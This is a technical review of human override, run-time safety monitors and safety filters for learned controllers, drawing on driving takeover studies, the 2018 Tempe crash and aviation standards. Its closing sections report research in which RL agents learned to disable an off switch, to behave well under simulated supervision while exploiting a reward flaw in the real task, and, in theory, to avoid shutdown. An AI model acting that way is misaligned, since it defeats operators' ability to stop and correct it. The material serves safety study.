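Gill-Lakhowal notes that valve fail positions and the standards PackML (for packaging machines) and ISA-88 (for batch processes) may already define exits, though engineers should check that these cover every case. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends withdrawing the controller's authority at random moments, comparing what happens with the approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. That delay is one of the numbers needed to check the timing condition.

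### The timing condition

Written out, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{equipment}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

with every time measured from the same starting point, such as the moment when a sensor reading crosses an alarm level.

For example, a tank with a floor area of 20 m² might have an alarm at 3.5 metres and overflow at 4 metres. If a learned controller pumps in 50 litres (0.05 m³) a second more than flows out, the level rises by 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 metres a second, so the water takes 200 seconds to rise from the alarm to the overflow level. If the operator needs 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 60 to rule out a faulty sensor and 10 to send the command, and the inlet valve needs 40 to close, the total is 140 seconds, which leaves a minute to spare.

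Mussi and colleagues use a version of this calculation called the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the chosen action needs to take effect. For the tank, it is 200 − 50 = 150 seconds after the alarm. An operator who is out of the room and takes three minutes to notice the alarm would be too late. Lowering the alarm level to 3 metres would double the available time to 400 seconds, enough for even this slow response, but it would also cause more false alarms.

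The hazard time depends on the controller as well as the tank. If the policy can raise the excess flow to 100 litres a second, the tank can overflow after 100 seconds, just as the prompt operator finishes sending the command. The calculation should therefore assume the worst action the controller can take. Capping the pump speed gives the operator more time.

Some processes leave no room for any of this. An elongated fusion plasma tends to drift up or down, and without active control the drift feeds on itself:

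$$x(t) = x_0 e^{t/\tau}$$

Suppose a sensor detects a displacement $x_0$ of 1 mm, the growth time $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds, and damage starts at 50 mm. The time available is 5 × ln 50, or about 20 milliseconds. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button when an expected light comes on. A sensor ten times as sensitive would add only 5 × ln 10, or about 12 milliseconds. To give a person 200 milliseconds, the sensor would have to detect a displacement thousands of times smaller than a proton. People can still set limits beforehand or decide not to start the process, but once it is running, only an automatic monitor can intervene in time.

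### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of human takeover come from automated driving. They describe people rather than RL controllers, and drivers have an advantage over most plant operators because the controls are already within reach.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one set of 520 cases from the literature, study averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues caution that simulators and real cars can give quite different results.

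The mean takeover time is a poor basis for design because some drivers respond much more slowly. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, takeovers with no urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The danger also continues after a driver's first input. From studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated that the budget contained 2.65 seconds of takeover time on average and another 6 seconds of buffer. Recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Much longer budgets can backfire because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

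Older work looked for factors that shorten takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found shorter times when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Times were longer when drivers were using handheld devices or doing visual tasks. The result on urgency is uncertain, because *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates urgent requests with times about 37% longer. It also links fast takeovers to harsher acceleration, less stable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of those crashes, but drivers also have to hurry in situations that are already more dangerous.

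Cars do not always request a takeover early enough for even an average driver to respond. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that the requests came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left the lane. A driver with an average reaction time who relied on the request would be out of the lane well before reacting.

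For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and kept their distance while the driver supervised. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average safety margin reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Shrinking margins are unsurprising when people take over because something is going wrong, and we cannot tell from the data what the automation would have done. But the hazard keeps developing after the person has control, so a designer who counts only the time up to the handover underestimates the time required.

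### Tempe, 2018

The best-documented failure of human override is probably a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car that Uber had fitted with its automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system was not an RL controller, but its designers relied on human override in the same way. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and cabin video.

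| Seconds to impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her track at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
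| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the emergency began, and its later alert left her a fifth of a second to react.

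Earlier in the same trip, the operator took control 3 seconds after the system warned her that it was about to disengage. If an alert had sounded when the radar first detected the pedestrian and she had responded as quickly, she would have taken control about 2.6 seconds, or 50 metres, before impact. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 22 metres. The last moment to start full braking was therefore roughly 1.1 seconds before impact, about when she looked up. However, operators would soon learn to ignore a system that sounded an alert for every object it could not classify.

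The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The operator had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. That evening, she looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber's procedures told her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, but this posture does not keep a person's eyes on the road.

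### Control rooms

Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid, railway and air-traffic operators, describe the same problem in control rooms. When people only supervise, their vigilance drops quickly, their fatigue grows, and they lose skills they no longer use. Staff who take manual control only once a year will therefore be out of practice when the work is hardest.

Operators in these industries usually have much more time to take over than drivers do. Air-traffic supervisors can decide up to one or two hours ahead how to divide airspace into sectors when they foresee a constraint, but they decide within minutes when a controller falls ill or a neighbouring sector overloads. Railway dispatchers have minutes after an accident and sometimes hours for a planned diversion. On the power grid, an overloaded line heats up and expands until automatic protection disconnects it, so operators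 have to relieve it before then.

How long the operator has to decide depends on the remedy. Suppose a line will disconnect in 10 minutes. If changing a power station's output takes 8 minutes, the Last Time To Decide on that remedy is 2 minutes away. If switching a substation to a different layout takes 1 minute, the operator has 9 minutes to decide. An assistant could display this deadline beside each recommendation, which would be more useful to the operator than a confidence score. The deadline would matter most when several lines overload together and the operator has to rank them.

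Minutes may not be enough for these operators because, unlike drivers, they have to diagnose a whole network and often coordinate with other control centres. Mussi and colleagues propose making the person a "director" who stays engaged by giving the software instructions throughout the shift. The idea is plausible, but their perspective paper reports no new measurements and leaves open how much human oversight is feasible. They also note that there is limited evidence on whether more transparent AI improves operators' response times.

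### Controllers that ask for help

If people cannot watch continuously, the controller could call them when it needs help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test this, called YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"). A "novice" policy has mastered its training tasks but faces unfamiliar ones that an "expert" can handle. At every step, a separate coordination policy decides which of the two acts. It has access to the novice's internal calculations but not the expert's, and it must learn when to hand over without practising with the expert.

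Help has a price. In a step where the expert acts, the score is

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R}$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward per step that the expert earns alone, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the cost of asking. At $\alpha = 1$, a novice that always hands over scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues tested each method at several values of $\alpha$ and combined the results, because a night shift with one operator and a fully staffed control room would price an interruption differently.

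One study compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice controller should ask an expert for help, in 19 simulated environments spanning grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Some methods triggered a request when the novice's confidence fell below a threshold, others when the situation looked unlike the training data. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several. To estimate how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained some request policies with access to the expert and the test tasks. These did substantially better in 10 environments. They also usually did better when they received raw observations of the situation than when they received only the novice's internal signals, which suggests that training a controller only to do its task doesn't give it a very usable measure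 of its own uncertainty.

Even these results are optimistic for a plant, because the experts are programs that take control in the same step as the request. If a controller acts ten times a second, a driver with an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would miss the first 27 steps. To allow for that delay, the controller must predict that it will need help soon, which is harder than recognising that it needs help now. The benchmark also applies the same penalty to every request, whereas the tenth alarm of the night probably burdens a tired operator more than the first.

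### When the operator is wrong

A person who can override a controller can also interrupt it when it is working well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, review evidence that both too little and too much trust cause errors. People who trust a system too little dismiss good advice. In one experiment, people who trusted too much followed advice labelled as AI-generated even when it contradicted their own correct judgement. In an incident before the Tempe crash, the operator of an Uber test vehicle took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The record doesn't show whether the automated system would have done better.

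RL makes mistaken overrides more likely because an operator may interrupt a policy while it is in one of the temporarily "bad" states that Ribeiro and colleagues describe. For example, a grid operator who sees a line's load climb halfway through a switching sequence might reverse the last step and leave the network in a worse state than it was in before the sequence or would have been in after it.

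Limiting the authority of both the operator and the controller is better than removing the override, because the operator is sometimes right when the controller is wrong. In the tank example, a cap on the excess inflow keeps the controller from using up the operator's 200 seconds, and an interlock could block an operator's command to close the outlet while the level is high and the pump is running. Railways already work this way. Mussi and colleagues point out that signalling is independent of the system in which people and AI reschedule trains, so a bad rescheduling decision from either can cause delays but not a safety-critical situation.

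An interlock may block a command that an operator needs in an emergency its designers did not anticipate. Plants can allow for this with a bypass that requires a key or a second person, though this slows the response.

Designers also have to decide whose command takes priority. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the Tempe collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Uber also limited its own controller's authority by suppressing braking for a second, without making sure that anyone else was ready to brake.

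## What intervenes when no person is fast enough?

When a hazard develops faster than a person can react, another program has to intervene. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A separately verified monitor tracks the equipment and replaces or corrects the learned controller's action when a safety limit is near. EASA's proposed "delegated oversight" would let such a program replace the human monitor.

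The F-16 fighter already has a monitor of this kind, with no learned components. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), and hard manoeuvres can make pilots faint or lose their bearings. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the jet's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. Otherwise the pilot flies as usual. Engineers only had to work out where the jet is heading and whether a pull-up would still clear the ground, not what a pilot might do. Run-time assurance for RL applies the same idea with a neural network in the pilot's place.

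### One cycle of the monitor

Each time the learned controller acts, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes an action. Nobody has verified it, so it could propose anything the actuators can do.
2. The monitor uses its own model of the equipment to predict where the action would lead.
3. If the equipment would stay within its limits, and the backup could still keep it there afterwards, the action goes through unchanged.
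4. Otherwise a simple backup controller acts, or the monitor alters the action.

Checking only whether the equipment is within its limits now is not enough. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that is exactly at the minimum safe distance from another but closing too fast to slow down in time. It has not yet broken the limit, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The *safe set* therefore contains only the states from which some available action can keep the equipment within its limits from then on.

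Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative for functions that engineers cannot certify with the usual design-time evidence. Its worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning of the group that drafted the standard. The monitor and the backup must meet the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed, so engineers still have to produce strong evidence, but for simpler programs. For every point in the operating range, designers must also find a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can cope with it. If either is missing, they must develop one or prohibit operation at that point.

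ASTM expects this approach to make it cheaper to upgrade the unverified function after certification. That could matter a lot for RL, because the evidence for the monitor would stay valid after retraining as long as the equipment and its limits did not change.

### Where the monitor has to act

Suppose a learned controller is driving a vehicle at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. The brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and they take 0.1 seconds to respond. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration, the vehicle needs a stopping distance of

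$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.1 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 1 + 10 = 11 \text{ m}$$

The monitor must therefore override the policy at 11 m, whatever the policy proposes. Changing any of the assumptions moves that line:

| Assumption | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| As above | 11 m |
| Distance sensor may read 1 m too far | 12 m |
| Speed sensor may read 0.5 m/s too low | 12.1 m |
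| Delay of 0.3 s | 13 m |
| Brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 13.5 m |
| Brakes manage only 2.5 m/s² | 21 m |

If the brakes have worn to 4 m/s² and the monitor still waits until 11 m to brake, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), even though the monitor's software works exactly as its engineers verified. The engineers could assume the worst brakes and set the threshold at 21 m, but a vehicle with good brakes would then stop for many obstacles that the policy was about to steer around.

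### Switching, shielding and filtering

The oldest design switches completely from the learned controller to the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to Seto and colleagues, who named it the Simplex architecture in 1998, and to Sha, who described it in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". In the braking example, a Simplex monitor does nothing until 11 m and then brakes fully.

Some backups can be used only once. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulated a six-rotor drone whose backup cut the motors and opened a parachute. Without a monitor, random winds pushed the drone out of its permitted airspace on about a quarter of flights. The simplest monitor opens the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary, but a large distance ends many flights needlessly, and with a small one the parachute sometimes opens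 too late.

Lazarus and colleagues therefore trained the monitor itself by RL, with one penalty for leaving the airspace and another for opening the parachute. They limited the monitor to a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as speed, wind and distance to the boundary, because a deep neural network would have been as hard to verify as the controller it was monitoring. This monitor consistently outperformed the fixed-distance rule.

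In shielding, the monitor blocks the unsafe actions on a list and lets the controller use the rest. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests such a filter on simulated delivery drones. Every second, each drone's policy chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The filter predicts the next second for all three choices, rejects those that would use up too much of the safety margin, and picks the remaining one closest to the policy's choice. If none passes, it picks the least bad. Checking every action is easy when there are three, but a valve that can open to any angle has no finite list of actions to check.

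A control-barrier filter handles continuous actions by making the smallest correction that keeps the equipment safe. Engineers first write a barrier function $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the equipment. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter then requires

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\kappa(h(x))$$

where $\dot{h}(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes if the equipment takes action $u$, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function, chosen by the engineers, with $\kappa(0)=0$. Deep inside the safe set, the margin may shrink quickly. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so the margin may not shrink at all. Of all the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

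$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_i(x,u) \ge -\kappa(h_i(x)) \ \text{ for every limit } i$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the action the policy proposes, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the action sent to the actuators, and $U$ is the set of actions the equipment can perform. The double bars denote the size of the difference, and each limit $i$ has its own barrier function $h_i$.

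For the braking vehicle (ignoring the delay), a suitable barrier function is

$$h = \sqrt{2ad} - v$$

which is the highest speed from which the vehicle could still stop within distance $d$, minus its actual speed. With $\kappa(h) = h$ and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter allows an acceleration of at most 0.6 m/s² when the obstacle is 20 m away. At 14.4 m it demands braking of at least 2.2 m/s², and at 10 m it demands the full 5 m/s². The filter therefore intervenes earlier than a Simplex switch, but more gently, and if the policy is already braking hard enough it changes nothing.

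### Tests on drones and a fighter jet

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) put a barrier filter around RL-trained policies. The policies flew a small spacecraft around another to view 99 points on the other's surface. The reward counted inspected points and subtracted fuel use but did not penalize collisions, so safety depended entirely on the filter, which limited the craft's speed and how near or far it could go. The filter's collision limit is the braking rule above, with weak thrusters (0.078 m/s²) in place of brakes.

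The researchers flew the manoeuvres with quadrotor drones in a cage, mostly at a scale of 65 m in space to 1 m in the laboratory. In the first six experiments, the controllers and the filter used simulated positions, and the drone only traced the resulting path. The researchers then repeated three of these experiments with a motion-capture system measuring the drone's real position and feeding it back.

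To test collision avoidance, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the policy with a conventional controller that steered straight at the other spacecraft. With simulated positions, the filter held the simulated craft at 10 m, the distance at which the two would touch. With measured positions, the craft crossed that limit and then hovered around it. The filter prevented a much deeper collision but did not enforce the 10 m limit. They suggest using barrier functions that allow for disturbances, which in effect moves the limit outwards, as in the table above.

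With a learned policy in control, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The craft flew a tighter orbit and used less fuel, but it could no longer inspect every point. When the same policy and filter ran on measured positions, noise in the measurements pushed the path towards the laboratory wall, and a second filter, which protected the drones themselves, had to intervene.

Singletary and colleagues tested a related method on a full-size aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system, called Guardrails, blends two commands:

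$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup takes over completely. The backup for these flights was a level 180-degree turn.

During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the restricted airspace in all 14 tests. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real actuators were more complicated than the modelled ones. Near the altitude limits, it bounced up and down as the pilot and the backup worked against each other. Guardrails began to intervene quite far above the floor.

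This is better evidence than the drone experiments, since a hostile pilot is a reasonable substitute for a bad policy. The substitute is imperfect because a neural network can reverse its command from one step to the next, much faster than a person can move a stick.

### Can engineers skip verifying the policy?

Run-time assurance is attractive because engineers who verify the monitor and the backup should not need to verify the policy. Hobbs and colleagues note that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. For the limits that the monitor enforces, run-time assurance works in theory because the equipment will stay inside them whatever the policy proposes, but in practice this depends on several conditions, some of which the policy can affect.

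Engineers must first know the safe set. Singletary and colleagues call constructing such sets perhaps the most fundamental challenge in this kind of control, because the computation needed for an exact answer grows steeply with the number of variables. Guardrails avoids this by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. If the simulated jet stays within the limits and completes its turn, the present state is safe. The model treats the jet as a single point and leaves out the wind, but it was accurate enough for an F-16, whose motion engineers understand very well. Many industrial processes have no comparable model. Researchers at the Drayton Valley water treatment plant, for example, had no simulator.

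The backup must also work from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. A level turn keeps a jet away from a fixed boundary but could put it in the path of another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues leave an evasive manoeuvre for future work. A chemical reactor's backup must shut off the feed before the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The policy determines which states the plant visits, so a policy that keeps the plant near the edge of the safe region most of the time will need the backup far more often than a cautious one would.

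### Faults that reach every layer

A monitor also needs correct information, and it may depend on the same sensors as the policy. This problem recurs throughout Hobbs and colleagues' hazard analysis of a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", in which a neural network trained by RL would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The analysts examined what would happen if a signal between components was wrong, missing, early, late, or too long or short.

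The design has three layers of protection. A barrier filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside the test range. A second monitor hands control to a safety pilot if quantities such as airspeed or the angle of the wings to the airflow leave a narrow range. The safety pilot can also take over at any time. The neural network, both monitors and the pilot's displays all receive the same position reports, so they could all be wrong at once if satellite positioning fails. Only the pilot has another source of information, the view from the cockpit, and the plan allows flights only in daylight and good visibility.

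Hobbs and colleagues therefore require both aircraft to check position data for plausibility, and the wingman to follow a contingency plan if the error becomes too large. Before each test, a separate check must confirm that the wingman is far enough from the boundary and the lead aircraft for the filter to work. If the filter itself fails, it must send an error signal that switches control to the safety pilot. This is sensible for a flight test, but an operational uncrewed wingman would have no pilot on board. Even with one, the handover brings back the timing problem the monitor is supposed to solve.

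The analysis also shows that the filter does not cover everything that matters. For example, it does not stop the wingman from lingering in the lead's jet wash, and the safety pilot must know this. The paper is a design study, so it has no failure rates, and it leaves designers to set the acceptable numbers of missed dangers and false alarms.

### Safe but useless

A safety filter can prevent every accident by stopping the equipment from doing its job. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) gives an extreme example in which an untrained policy had to fly a drone through narrow mazes. Every flight without the filter hit a wall, while the flights with it avoided the walls but never reached the goal.

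Zongo and Wei's results are more worrying, because their filter interfered without measurably improving safety. They trained a policy to keep drones at least 100 m apart, then used the filter to correct its actions while an adversary falsified position and speed readings from satellite navigation. They based the corrections on the most dangerous traffic consistent with those readings. At its most cautious setting, the filter overrode 100% of the policy's decisions even when the falsification was slight. Yet at every level of caution, the number of near-collisions was statistically indistinguishable from the number without a filter.

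Zongo and Wei blame the filter's short horizon. It predicted only one second ahead, but the policy had learned to resolve conflicts through sequences of speed changes over many seconds, and each override disrupted the sequence. The filter also accounted only for the drone's own speed change, which may have been a poor assumption when every drone was adjusting its speed.

Zongo and Wei got much better results by leaving the actions unchanged and giving the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as its input. Averaged over all levels of satellite-data falsification, near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated run, but with accurate data they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. More importantly for certification, this method depends on the policy responding correctly, so engineers would still have to verify the policy. They acknowledge that a regulator who demands proof may prefer the filter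 on actions, even though it performed worse in their tests.

Frequent overrides cause another problem if the controller keeps learning in service. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that an adaptive controller counteracts the filter's corrections if it receives no information about them, which can make the aircraft less stable.

### Checking every answer in advance

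Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead check the neural network's answers before it is used in flight. They apply this to ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB. Neural networks can store nearly the same information in much less space, but they get some entries wrong.

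A Safety Net keeps a list of the network's errors. Engineers run the network on every entry in the original table and save the correct answer wherever the network gives a different one. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The networks for horizontal advice matched 99.65% of the table, and the complete system took up 4.76 MiB. The networks for vertical advice matched 97.77%, and the complete system took up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for corrections. The vertical table has about 36 million entries, so a 2.23% error rate leaves about 800,000 corrections to store.

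The combined system gives the table's answer at every listed point, a stronger result than any sample of tests could provide. But real aircraft fly between those points, where the software uses the nearest point and the original system interpolates between several, so the two can give different advice. The simplified horizontal version also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of conditions would require up to about 10,000 times as many states per network.

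Safety Nets remove the need to trust the neural network, but only because someone has already worked out the right answer for every entry in a table. Most RL controllers have no such table. Engineers train a policy for a water system or a chemical plant because they can't calculate the best action for every state. Checking against a table also can't reveal mistakes in the table. If the original calculation recommended a climb where the pilot should descend, the Safety Net would recommend the climb too.

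## Does being overridden change what a controller learns?

Overrides during training can change what a controller learns, because they change what the equipment does next and therefore the reward that follows. If overrides usually reduce reward, the controller may learn to avoid the situations in which people or monitors intervene. If they usually prevent bad outcomes, it may learn to rely on them. For example, a pump controller that cannot disconnect its stop button could still learn not to run the pump that operators tend to take over, even if that pump is efficient.

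### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot earns nothing for the interrupted trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its designers never meant rain to count against outdoor work.

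A learning controller is *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not have this effect in the long run. However often people have interrupted it, it should come to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In symbols, the equipment follows the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the controller's own policy, $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is what it must do when interrupted, $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The controller learns from the mixture, but the definition requires $\pi$ itself to approach the best uninterrupted policy as $\theta$ rises towards 1.

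Orseau and Armstrong show with an abstract example that some algorithms fail this test. Their numbers would fit a controller that can fill a tank through either of two mains. Each step earns 1 through the north main and 0.9 through the south main. With a discount factor of 0.5, the north main is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and the south main is worth 1.8. Suppose a repair crew is working near the north main, and half the time an operator shuts the north main's valve at the second step, which then earns 0.

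Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move it towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the equipment actually takes there. Q-learning uses the best available next action instead. The first step through the north main earns a reward of 1, and the best next action is to continue, which is worth 2. Q-learning's target is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not the operator shuts the valve.

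Sarsa's target is also 2 if nobody intervenes. If the operator shuts the valve, that step earns 0 and everything after it adds at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The average is 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so Sarsa settles on the south main. If it has stopped exploring by the time the crew leaves, it stays there. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change called Safe Sarsa, which calculates the target from an action drawn from the controller's own policy rather than the one the operator imposed.

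Both guarantees require the controller to keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always intervened in some state would prevent that, so Orseau and Armstrong let the controller ignore some interruptions at random, but fewer over time. In one of their schedules, an interruption takes effect with probability $1 - c/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state. With $c = 1$, 1 in 10 presses of the stop button would still fail after 100 visits, and 1 in 100 after 10,000. No plant could accept such a button, since even the lowest safety integrity level requires a safety function to cut the risk more than tenfold. Engineers could use a schedule like this in a simulator, where a missed stop harms nobody. The proofs also assume that the controller can get from any state to any other, which is not true once a pipe in the plant has burst.

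### What this implies for PPO

Engineers often train controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Like Sarsa, PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from data generated by its current policy. Q-learning is *off-policy* and can learn from data generated by another policy or a person. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include PPO, can easily be made safely interruptible. PPO learns from the rewards that follow its actions, including those after an override, so I expect the bias in the two-mains example to affect it too.

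Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that an on-policy algorithm can still ignore overrides when it learns, as a version of Sarsa equivalent to Safe Sarsa does. They trained four algorithms in a small grid world where a supervisor could halt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa mostly left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, learned to disable it.

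In another of their tests, a supervisor first ran the policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward there. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced policies that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. A plant controller could do this only if its inputs differed between simulator and plant, but they usually do, slightly.

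Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. The algorithms that left the off switch alone treated random moves like interruptions, so they also led the agent into a bottle of whisky that made its later moves random. In a plant, a controller trained this way might not allow for a sticking valve. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes handle both cases correctly by choosing whether to record the command or the action the equipment took. Q-learning ignores the difference between the two if the training data contain the action, but learns to allow for it if they contain the command. Engineers could therefore record the action for overrides and the command for faults.

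### Would a controller have reason to accept being switched off?

Safe interruptibility removes a bias from learning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask instead what a robot should do if it can prevent a person from switching it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and being off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain about $U$. If the person allows the action exactly when $U$ is not negative, waiting is worth

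$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two choices, so the robot never loses by waiting. It gains whenever it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can book a hotel at once or ask the person first. The value of the booking, $U$, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the person approves 60% of the time, with an average benefit of 30, so asking is worth 18 on average.

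The result depends on the person judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to reverse the result. If $U$ lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth only 40.5, so asking stops being worthwhile once about 1.2% of answers are wrong or misheard. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even when the person is perfectly rational, a robot with private information may do best by avoiding shutdown. This problem would be familiar in a control room, where a plant controller often reads more sensors than an operator can watch.

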